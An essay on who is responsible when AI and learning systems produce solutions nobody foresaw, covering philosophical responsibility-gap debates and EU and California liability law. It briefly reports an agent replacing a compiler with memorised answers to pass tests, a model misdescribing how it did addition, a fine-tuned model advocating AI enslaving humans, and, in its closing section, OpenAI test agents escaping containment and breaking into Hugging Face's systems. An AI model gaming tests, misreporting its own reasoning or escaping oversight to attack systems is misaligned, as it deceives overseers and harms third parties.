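Matt Pines, the head of PSI, notes in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* (2026) that in physics, unlike mathematics, experiments have to confirm what a computer concludes. The same is true of engineering, because a proof about equations cannot show that a piece of metal behaves as they predict.

An early example is the antenna on Space Technology 5, three small NASA satellites launched in March 2006. Hornby, Lohn and Linden described its design in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011). They used an evolutionary algorithm instead of a neural network. The program generated many shapes, simulated how well each would work, and made new shapes by varying the best ones. The first designs they built outperformed a contractor's hand-designed antenna in tests. When NASA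 changed the satellites' orbit, the researchers changed how the program scored designs and had new ones in less than a month. The antenna that flew looked like a badly bent paper clip. The simulator used well-known physical laws, but these gave an engineer no obvious reason to bend the wire that way.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses neural networks to design the metal structures that carry signals on wireless chips. A network learns to predict how a pattern of metal will behave, and a search program uses its predictions to find a pattern that does what the engineers want. In 2022, Liu, Karahan and Sengupta reported measurements of an amplifier designed this way, whose maximum output never fell below about half of its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. The structures look random, and when Princeton presented the group's later work in January 2025, Sengupta said that people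 cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional ones. He added that human designers still have to correct some problems.

Measurements confirm that a device works under the tested conditions. A laboratory can test an amplifier at every frequency in its range, but not at every combination of temperature, age and manufacturing flaws. An engineer who knows why the device works can often tell which combinations are likely to matter. Without that knowledge, she has to test more widely or restrict the device to the conditions she has tested.

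When a test is very expensive, people want the explanation first. In *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* (2025), Anil Ananthaswamy reported on physicists who used a program to design gravitational-wave detectors. They needed months to understand one design, which sends the light through an additional ring three kilometres long. They calculated that it could have made LIGO, the American detector, 10 to 15% more sensitive, but nobody would rebuild a detector of that size just to test a design they did not understand.

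### Which tasks have a reliable check

People can safely accept an answer they did not foresee if they can state exactly what it has to satisfy and check directly that it does. They can do this for factors, counterexamples and formal proofs, and for solutions to many everyday planning problems. A school timetable may be very hard to construct, but anyone can check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Engineers can also check devices such as the antenna and the amplifier, but only under conditions they can reproduce in a test.

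Checks on software vary more. If programmers have written a formal specification, they can prove that a program meets it, but most programs only have to pass tests. In the SpecBench experiment, an agent replaced a compiler with memorised answers, which shows how little passing tests can establish about a program.

An answer is also easier to check than a learned solution. A correct proof stays correct regardless of what the network that produced it does next, but testing a diagnostic network on past patients cannot confirm that its next diagnosis will be right.

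Many of the decisions people most want help with cannot be checked when they are made. If a model suggests an unusual treatment, a company strategy or a change in the law, the results may take years to appear, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A doctor considering the treatment can look at the model's past record and judge whether its reasons make medical sense. If she cannot follow the reasons, she has only the record, which may contain few cases like her patient's.

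## Who is responsible for a solution nobody foresaw

Suppose the doctor goes ahead with the unusual treatment and it harms the patient. The patient will want to know who is responsible. The network's makers did not choose the procedure that led to the suggestion, and the doctor had no good way to tell that it was wrong.

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts (or was at fault for not knowing them) and had enough control to act differently. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that she must be able to respond to moral reasons, which is why people do not blame small children.

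With ordinary machines, someone usually meets these conditions. According to Matthias, the manufacturer passes control of a machine to the operator by describing in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects that. Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, is not to blame if it falls into a hole, and society bears the loss.

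### Matthias's argument

Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines undermine this arrangement. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know and control what it does.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. So they are not responsible for harm that comes from behaviour they could not predict or control.
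4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for such harm.

He calls this a responsibility gap. He does not argue for the fourth step, but Vallor and Vierkant (2024) write in *Find the Gap* that most philosophers accept it for today's machines. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* points out that blame makes sense only if its target can understand it and respond.

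One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. The company may even have a proof that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but this doesn't rule out a half-hour wait along the way.

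Another example is a network that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. Its programmer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would more often report cancer in healthy people. A false alarm can cause serious emotional and financial harm. But Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame, because the programmer favored the less dangerous kind of error and everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand.

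Matthias traces the loss of control to a change in the programmer's role. She starts as a "coder" who controls every statement, but she loses that control with a neural network. If the machine keeps learning in use, she also has to let it make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Its users then shape its behaviour too, as passengers do with an elevator that learns. In genetic programming, where a computer produces programs by varying and selecting earlier ones, she does not write the program that solves the problem. She has become a "creator" of "software organisms" whose exact code she does not know and cannot check for errors.

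A human expert could approve every output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this solution because the cancer network is meant for clinics that have no experienced pathologist and would not need the network if they did. He adds that some machines work too fast for a person to follow, such as one that controls 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. His reply is convincing for a remote clinic but weaker for a hospital that employs pathologists and buys a network to save their time, since that hospital could pay for more checking. Matthias also counts supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic, but in that case someone has decided that checking is not worth the cost.

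The two examples support the second premise to different degrees. The manufacturer never had a chance to test the version of the elevator that stranded the executive. A diagnostic network whose weights stay fixed after training is easier to assess, because its makers can measure how often it is wrong.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

People can control whether to use a machine without controlling what it does. Vallor and Vierkant say the most obvious reply to Matthias is that whoever used the machine chose something "predictably unpredictable". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. He can be to blame for sending it if he had enough knowledge and training to understand the risk. The same goes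 for a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing about a risk does not make a person responsible for what follows. Someone who goes on holiday knows that criminals might attack her, but she is not responsible if they do. This traveller mainly risks her own safety and the criminals do the wrong, whereas the owner of a self-driving car puts other people at risk. A closer comparison is a careful driver, who knows that every trip carries a small risk to pedestrians. Few people would blame her for an accident she could not have avoided, so the objection still holds, and a person is to blame only if she took a risk she should not have taken.

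Matthias argues that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as medical diagnosis. This may justify using them, but it does not show that nobody controlled the decision to use them. A clinic may have had good reasons to buy the network, and it can still explain them to the patient.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

People can often foresee a kind of harm without knowing when it will happen or to whom. Suppose a network reports cancer in 3% of healthy patients. A clinic that tests 10,000 healthy people should expect about 300 false alarms. It cannot know which patients will get them, but it knows those patients will be frightened and may spend money they cannot spare. It can arrange a second test before anyone starts treatment.

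Matthias anticipates this reply, writing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. But responsibility does not usually require a guarantee. A restaurant that stores meat at room temperature is responsible if guests fall ill, even though it cannot predict which ones will.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the kind of harm is new. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, which experts had not expected. A company that had done the same by accident before the experiment would have had a good excuse, but a developer who trains a model on such code after the publication, without testing its wider behaviour, has a much weaker one. What a person should have known therefore depends on what others had published by then. Researchers have known since at least 2020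 that networks with equal scores can behave differently on images from an unfamiliar camera, so a clinic that replaces its camera has a reason to test its network again, even if it can't predict what will change.

Matthias's first premise may also set a higher standard for engineers than people set for one another. Vallor and Vierkant review psychological research suggesting that people often don't know why they act as they do and make up reasons afterwards. Hunger, tiredness and stereotypes seem to affect people's decisions without their noticing. Some of these findings are disputed, but if even some are right, responsibility cannot require full knowledge and control, or hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. This does not settle how much knowledge is enough. A person who loses her temper at least knows roughly what an angry person may do, while a developer may have no idea which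 procedure a network has learned.

### Earlier choices, volunteers and organisations

A person who has an excuse at the moment of the harm may still be to blame for an earlier fault. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame, and point out that the earlier fault can be someone else's. A saboteur who damages a car can be to blame for a crash in which the driver did nothing wrong. Likewise, engineers whose negligence causes a self-driving car to crash are indirectly to blame, although nobody was driving.

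Tracing responsibility back to an earlier fault works only if there was one. A network may learn an unwanted procedure even when its developers wrote a specification that seemed sensible, had no reason to reject the random seed, and ran tests that the network passed. With a different seed, the same careful work might have produced a network without the problem.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that someone in high office, such as a general, should accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check". They object that this is a form of scapegoating, and that the user of a self-driving car usually holds no such office. A volunteer can promise to explain what happened and pay for the damage, but her promise can't make her guilty of a mistake she did not make.

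Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold the user responsible. On their view, a society should let someone act freely only if she can respect the same freedom in others and take the blame when she does not. A machine cannot do this, so it acts under its user's right to act, and the user is responsible for what it does. This rule always identifies someone to hold responsible, but often it is the person who knows least about the learned solution. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites Elish's warning that automated cars can create "moral crumple zones", in which the people who use the technology take blame that belongs to those who own and control it.

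Organisations are often better placed than individuals to take responsibility, because they can keep records of errors, pay for tests and change their methods. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can itself deserve blame. But in a large organisation, each person's contribution to a harm may be too small to justify blaming her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this "problem of many hands" is older than AI, and that AI makes it worse by adding participants. A crash may involve a driver, a car maker, two software companies, a licensing agency and data from thousands of other drivers.

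Vallor and Vierkant doubt that fining the company would satisfy anyone if an autonomous vehicle drove through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. They think blame is useful mainly because people who have to face those they have hurt can learn to act better, but the people who build and run an automated system seldom meet its victims. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, and it would remain even if engineers could predict every output.

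### Blame, answers, compensation and prevention

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "responsible" for several different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because a private contractor will not reveal how its software works.
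- **Active responsibility:** engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias's argument mainly concerns the first gap. The public accountability gap can arise with an ordinary program whose code is secret. Danaher mentions a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that also lists a compensation gap, in which nobody pays for the damage. If we treat the two kinds of accountability as one, we have four gaps to distinguish.

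| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | When a person has it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Others may condemn her conduct | She knew or should have known of the danger, and could have acted better |
| Answerability | She owes an account of what she did and why | She contributed to a harm that she had a duty to guard against |
| Duty to compensate | She pays for the loss | A fair rule assigns the cost to her, whether or not she was at fault |
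| Duty to prevent | She reduces the risk before and after a harm | She can affect the risk, and her role gives her the task |

The condition for answerability comes from Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would wrong the parents a second time if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. They can demand that he explain what happened and assure them he took care, and he owes them an answer even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

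Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Its engineer, Carol, wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather. Its owner, Dan, bought fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they cause one on a foggy day. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against it, so both have to answer for it. Testers, regulators and the designers of the warning display may have to answer for it too.

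Kiener concludes that too many people are responsible, not too few. This creates a practical dilemma, because victims cannot question everyone and it would be arbitrary to pick out one or two. He suggests that someone can help solve it by stepping forward to take responsibility. That person was already answerable, so others can hold her to account without treating her unfairly.

A defender of Matthias could accept all this and say that the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that, once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why blame is also needed, unless their answers reveal a fault. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame matters because people who can always escape it have less incentive to be careful. This is a good reason to look hard for faults, but not to blame people who weren't at fault.

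The victim may also want to know why the software classified the fog as clear weather. Carol can explain how she tested the software and why she released it, but if it is a neural network, perhaps nobody can explain the mistake. Kiener accepts this, since on his account a person answers for her own conduct and need not give a detailed causal explanation.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if responsibility for a machine's action can be traced to a person, that person is responsible, and if it cannot, the demand to hold someone responsible has no proper target, so nothing is missing. Tigard also regards responsibility as a flexible practice. People already hold one another to account when dogs bite unpredictably, and they can demand that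 AI systems do better in future. Vallor and Vierkant agree that the practice is flexible but think Tigard is too optimistic about extending it to machines that have nothing to fear from anyone's anger.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

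The argument works against that definition, but Matthias did not need the definition. He wrote that nobody has enough control over certain machine actions to take responsibility for them, which is a coherent claim. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that nobody is to blame for some harms, and call these accidents. They think others see a responsibility gap because they imagine a human in the machine's place. A soldier who killed the civilians would face a war crimes charge, so it seems that someone must be guilty when an autonomous weapon kills them. They suggest comparing the machine to a young child instead, since neither can respond properly to moral reasons.

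In their view, the real problem is a control gap. A machine has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and this exposes others to an unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. Both may cause the same injuries, but only the drunk driver took an unacceptable risk. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close any control gap before it causes harm.

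Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke find this too lenient, because an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does wrong. But the employee can understand what she did, so the comparison may again put a person in the machine's place. A more serious difficulty is deciding which risks are acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. They would permit machines that fail as rarely as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has established what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. Engineers also understand how a bridge carries its load much better than they understand how a network reaches its answers.

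Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to let one of them down, and may suffer for it for years. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to carry that burden, provided people accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. Critics reply that someone still chose to hand over the decision. Danaher answers that this choice can be entirely justified, as it is when two farmers ask an arbitrator to settle a land dispute, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

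He limits the argument to such choices, and to machines that are reliable and take proper account of the values in conflict. The argument therefore does not cover a false diagnosis of cancer, which is a mistake rather than a tragic choice. A hospital may also find it hard to confirm that a network weighs the patients' interests properly, because two networks that agree on every past case may do so for different reasons.

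### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a remedy, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. The version Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018 has two conditions, which apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

The first, tracking, requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. For example, a clinic that wants to find cancers without harming healthy patients needs someone who notices when false alarms increase and can change the settings or stop using the network.

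The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system knows enough about what it can and cannot do, understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires anyone to predict or approve each output. A self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read and little unexpected traffic, might satisfy both without a supervisor. A system that rewrites itself in ways that no longer reflect its designers' or users' reasons might fail to meet them however many people watch it. The conditions also widen the search for responsible people. When a self-driving Uber car ran over a pedestrian, a human operator was on board, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also examine the company and the regulators.

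Some argue that explaining a network's internal workings is neither sufficient nor necessary for someone to be responsible for using it. An explanation may come only after the harm, and only a few specialists may understand it. But a manager who knows that a network is opaque and where it tends to fail can be responsible for using it without being able to explain it.

Much depends on how much knowledge tracing requires. Test scores can hide large differences between networks, and developers often discover a new model's abilities only after training it. If tracing required a complete list of a model's abilities and weaknesses, no large language model would pass. A looser standard might let a company comply by appointing someone to take the blame. The standard is most useful before any harm occurs. If nobody in the chain knows enough to meet it, that is a reason not to use the system yet, and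 anyone who uses it anyway can be blamed for that choice.

### One wrong diagnosis

In a case like Matthias's, a rural clinic without a pathologist uses a network to look for cancer cells, and the network reports lung cancer in a healthy farmer. He sells his animals to pay for the journey to a city hospital and for more tests, which show he was never ill.

In one version of the story, the makers had measured a false-alarm rate of 3% on images from this clinic and told the clinic. The clinic warned the farmer that the result needed confirming. In another, the clinic had recently bought a new microscope. Nobody had tested the network on the new images, and the false-alarm rate had risen to 20%.

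In the first version, probably nobody is to blame, because the clinic would miss cancers without the network, and accepting some false alarms to avoid this is reasonable. In the second, whoever approved the new microscope without a test may be to blame, and so may the makers if they didn't warn that a change of equipment could matter. A nurse who only passed on the result has an excuse. Nobody could have predicted this farmer's result in either version, so that fact cannot explain why blame is appropriate in only one of them.

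The clinic and the network's makers owe the farmer an answer in both versions. They can tell him how they tested the network, what they knew about its errors, and why they preferred false alarms to missed cancers, but they may not be able to tell him what it detected in his cells.

The patient's loss is the same whether or not anyone was careless. He was harmed by a setting that protects other patients from missed cancers, which is a good reason for them to share the cost of compensating him. The clinic could spread that cost through its fees, or the state could spread it through taxes or insurance. The law can also require a company to pay without proof of fault.

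**Prevention.** Before the farmer arrived, the makers and the clinic already had duties to test the network on the clinic's own images and arrange affordable second tests. Now that they know about his case, they also have to record the error, look for others and warn clinics with the same equipment. If they do nothing, they cannot plead ignorance to the next patient.

People are not to blame for harm from an unforeseen solution if they took reasonable care to discover the risks, could not have expected that kind of harm, and had good reason to use the network given what they knew. People who failed to run an obvious test or ignored earlier errors have no such excuse. Even those who are not to blame still owe the victim an answer, and the fact that nobody foresaw the harm has little bearing on who should pay compensation.

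People who expect surprises have a weaker excuse than people who had no reason to expect them. OpenAI expects its models to have new abilities that are still unknown. If one of these causes harm, the company may be able to say that it did not foresee that particular ability, but it still had reason to prepare for unknown ones.

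## How the law treats harm from unforeseen solutions

Courts often have to decide who pays for an injury without deciding who is morally to blame. A company may argue that nobody could have known what its network would do. This can be a good defense against a negligence claim, but it usually helps much less against a strict liability claim.

### Negligence and strict liability

A person is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care and thereby injures someone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a California committee's analysis of a bill on AI, lists what an injured person has to prove:

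- The defendant had a duty to take care.
- The defendant breached that duty, by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.
- The breach was the legal cause of the injury.

Foreseeability matters for both breach and causation, because courts are reluctant to treat a harm nobody could have expected as the legal result of carelessness. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm. That person need not have expected the details, such as which patient would get a false alarm.

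Under strict liability, a person pays for harm even if she was careful. The committee's examples are dangerous animals, abnormally dangerous activities and certain products. The keeper of a tiger pays if it escapes and bites someone, however strong the cage was. According to *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), strict liability lets people take certain risks for their own purposes but makes them bear the loss if things go wrong. Product liability is a narrower form, in which the maker pays only if the product was defective.

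Suppose a cleaning robot hits a pushchair because its network has learned to overlook pushchairs in front of colourful posters. In a negligence case, the court examines what the makers did before the accident. They may have taken every step a careful engineer would and still ended up with this network. In a product liability case, the court examines the robot, and a robot that drives into pushchairs is unsafe whether or not anyone could have known.

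American courts have moved from negligence to strict liability before, when products became more complex and victims of product failures found negligence harder to prove.

Foreseeability still matters in product liability. Under the main American approach, a victim who claims that a product's design was defective may have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. This requirement is hard to apply to neural networks because the alternative may differ only in its random seed, and a court probably would not consider that a different design.

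### What a victim can prove about a network

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, described several hypothetical accidents and asked what an expert witness could prove about each. They assumed that the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents, training data and logs.

In one case, a cleaning robot in a pedestrian zone hits a pushchair parked in front of a banner with similar colours. The pushchair is damaged and the baby slightly injured. The network may have taken the pushchair for part of the banner, but there are other possible causes:

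- Vandals put stickers on the banner that confused the network.
- Someone jammed the robot's sensors or hacked its controls.
- The supplier failed to send out an update that would have fixed a known fault, or the operator failed to install it.
- The employee who was watching the robots from a control room missed the danger.

If the robot keeps a list of the objects it has detected, an expert can show that the pushchair was not on the list. She may also be able to rule out jammed sensors. This might be enough to start a case, but the pushchair could still have rolled into the robot because its brake was off. The company may be able to show that the same robot stops properly in an almost identical scene with slightly different lighting. And the expert may be unable to trace the collision to anything particular in the picture.

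The victim's best hope in a negligence case is to find a human decision to challenge. In one version of the story, the makers had updated the robot because it kept mistaking harmless things for obstacles and leaving patches of street dirty. The update made it ignore objects detected with lower confidence, including the pushchair. Although nobody chose how the network recognises pushchairs, somebody chose the confidence level required for the robot to stop, and a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

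In a second case, a child runs towards a delivery drone as it lands. The drone fails to abort the landing, hits and seriously injures the child, and then crashes into a parked car. If the drone has separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning a route and controlling the rotors, an expert may be able to find out which part failed. If a single network turns camera images directly into rotor commands, it may leave no intermediate record that a person can read.

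These accidents are hypothetical, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues chose difficult ones. They left out accidents that insurance would cover, such as those involving self-driving cars, and assumed that the victim sues the supplier of an AI component as well as the company that runs the machine. The cases show how proof can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The European Union's new rules on products

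The EU has imposed liability without fault for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so courts have not yet applied it. Victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

Software now counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the directive's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain lawmakers' aims, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's own device or over the internet, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a company that builds such software into a robot and sells the robot can be liable for defects in the software.

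A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. Under the legislation's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning that a network may behave unpredictably would not make an unsafe product safe.

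Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. The maker of Matthias's elevator, which had changed its own settings since the sale, would have relied on this exemption. The directive removes the exemption for defects in software within the manufacturer's control, and the recitals mention machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the changed version counts as a new product from that moment.

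### Disclosure and presumptions

A victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see a document. Judges can also require the company to make the evidence easy to understand, which may mean writing new documents.

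Even complete disclosure may not explain a network's mistake. Courts therefore have to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacks a required log.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

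If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, courts also presume that the defect caused it.

Another presumption addresses opacity. If technical or scientific complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage. The court then presumes that point. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and also mention cases where the victim would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove her claim. She does not have to show why the system is hard to explain in order to rely on the presumption.

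In 2021, an appeal court in Barcelona required conclusive proof of causation and refused to rely on probabilities, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof*. The firm thinks some of the revised directive's presumptions will change little in practice, but that the one for failing to disclose evidence is a substantial change.

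Manufacturers can rebut every presumption, and lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. In cases about neural networks, though, the effect may be close to a reversal. Once a court presumes a defect, the manufacturer has to show that the network was safe enough, even though it may understand the network's mistake no better than the victim does. The network's opacity then counts against the manufacturer rather than the victim.

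### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, rather than what the company knew, and it covers the whole time the product was in the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its robot therefore has to keep up with research after the sale.

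A defect can be impossible to predict and still easy to discover. Nobody could have worked out from the specification that the robot would learn to overlook pushchairs in front of colourful posters, but anyone could have discovered this by testing the finished network with that scene. On this reading, although the defence seems suited to unforeseen solutions, it would rarely help the makers of a finished network, because a test with the right input reveals the fault.

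A manufacturer would reply that nobody can test every scene a robot might encounter, and that a fault is discoverable only if there is a feasible way to look for it. This argument is reasonable when the failure depends on an unusual combination of circumstances. It is weaker for changes in lighting, background or camera, which researchers have long known to cause failures. The recital about unexpected behaviour also supports a narrow defence, although recitals only guide how the articles are interpreted and are not binding.

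Results may differ between countries because member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if they can justify them as in the public interest. An expert group set up by the Commission had recommended denying the defence for systems that keep learning in use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect safety regulators to ban such learning in most machines that could injure people, but stress that networks with fixed weights are also unpredictable.

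### One accident under both rules

The drone accident shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the makers had tested thousands of landings, many with running children, and the drone had aborted every time it should have. On the day of the accident, the child wore a grey coat on grey paving in fading light, and the network did not detect him.

| Question | Negligence | Product Liability Directive |
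|---|---|---|
| What does the court examine? | How carefully the makers designed and tested the drone | How safe the drone was |
| What do the parents have to show was wrong? | A careful maker would have done more | The public is entitled to expect a safer drone |
| Does it matter what the makers could foresee? | Yes. They could foresee that children run towards drones, but they tested for that | Much less, unless the defect was undiscoverable |
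| What link do the parents have to show? | More care would have prevented the injury | The defect caused the injury, which the court may presume |
| Who probably wins? | The makers | The parents |

To win a negligence claim, the parents would have to show that the tests fell short, for example because all of them took place in bright light, and that tests at dusk would have revealed the problem. If the makers had done no tests with children, the parents' case would be much stronger, even though the network might be exactly the same.

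Under the directive, the makers cannot defend themselves by showing that they were careful. They could try to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, but a test with a child in a grey coat would have revealed it. Courts may reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault, so the makers could also argue that the child ran towards the drone. This argument is unlikely to help them much when the child is small. The car's owner can claim as well, unless she used the car only for work.

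Some countries might apply an even stricter rule and make whoever flies a drone pay for any injury it causes. The parents would then only have to prove that the drone hit their child. Without such a rule, they can sue the delivery company only for its own negligence, such as sending the drone out in unsuitable weather. The directive covers manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, but not a business that merely uses the product.

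In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make negligence claims of this kind easier too. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who sue the user of an AI system therefore still depend on national negligence law.

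### The right to an explanation

Some people who object to an automated decision are not seeking money. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk (case C-203/22).

The court held that EU data protection law entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling the person how much different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against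 the company's interest in secrecy.

A company can provide the second kind of explanation without understanding its network, by running it again with a higher income or a longer credit history and seeing what changes. The results show the customer what she might correct or dispute. But the ruling also refers to the principles actually used, and perhaps nobody knows which principles a neural network used. A fluent description of them may be wrong, as Claude's account of how it did addition was.

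The right applies to decisions that a machine makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not require anyone to understand a network before using it.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a civil case by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presented the law as a simple guardrail that would last as the technology develops.

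The Assembly committee thought the principle was obvious. Its analysis mentions a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist. The airline seemed to suggest that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The committee knew of no defendant in California who had tried the same defence, and doubted it would work.

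TechNet, a group representing technology companies, objected that California's AB 316 would prevent defendants from arguing about foreseeability and could lead to strict liability for any harm involving AI. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. The California Legislature's *AB 316* records that legislators still amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

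An earlier legislative analysis had expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. As amended, the bill prevents a company from escaping a case by blaming the AI, but the company can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. The victim must still prove their claim.

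### The suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued over the attack on November 16. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

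The state relies on what OpenAI allegedly knew. It says the company had warned of cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade, left out safeguards during experiments, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

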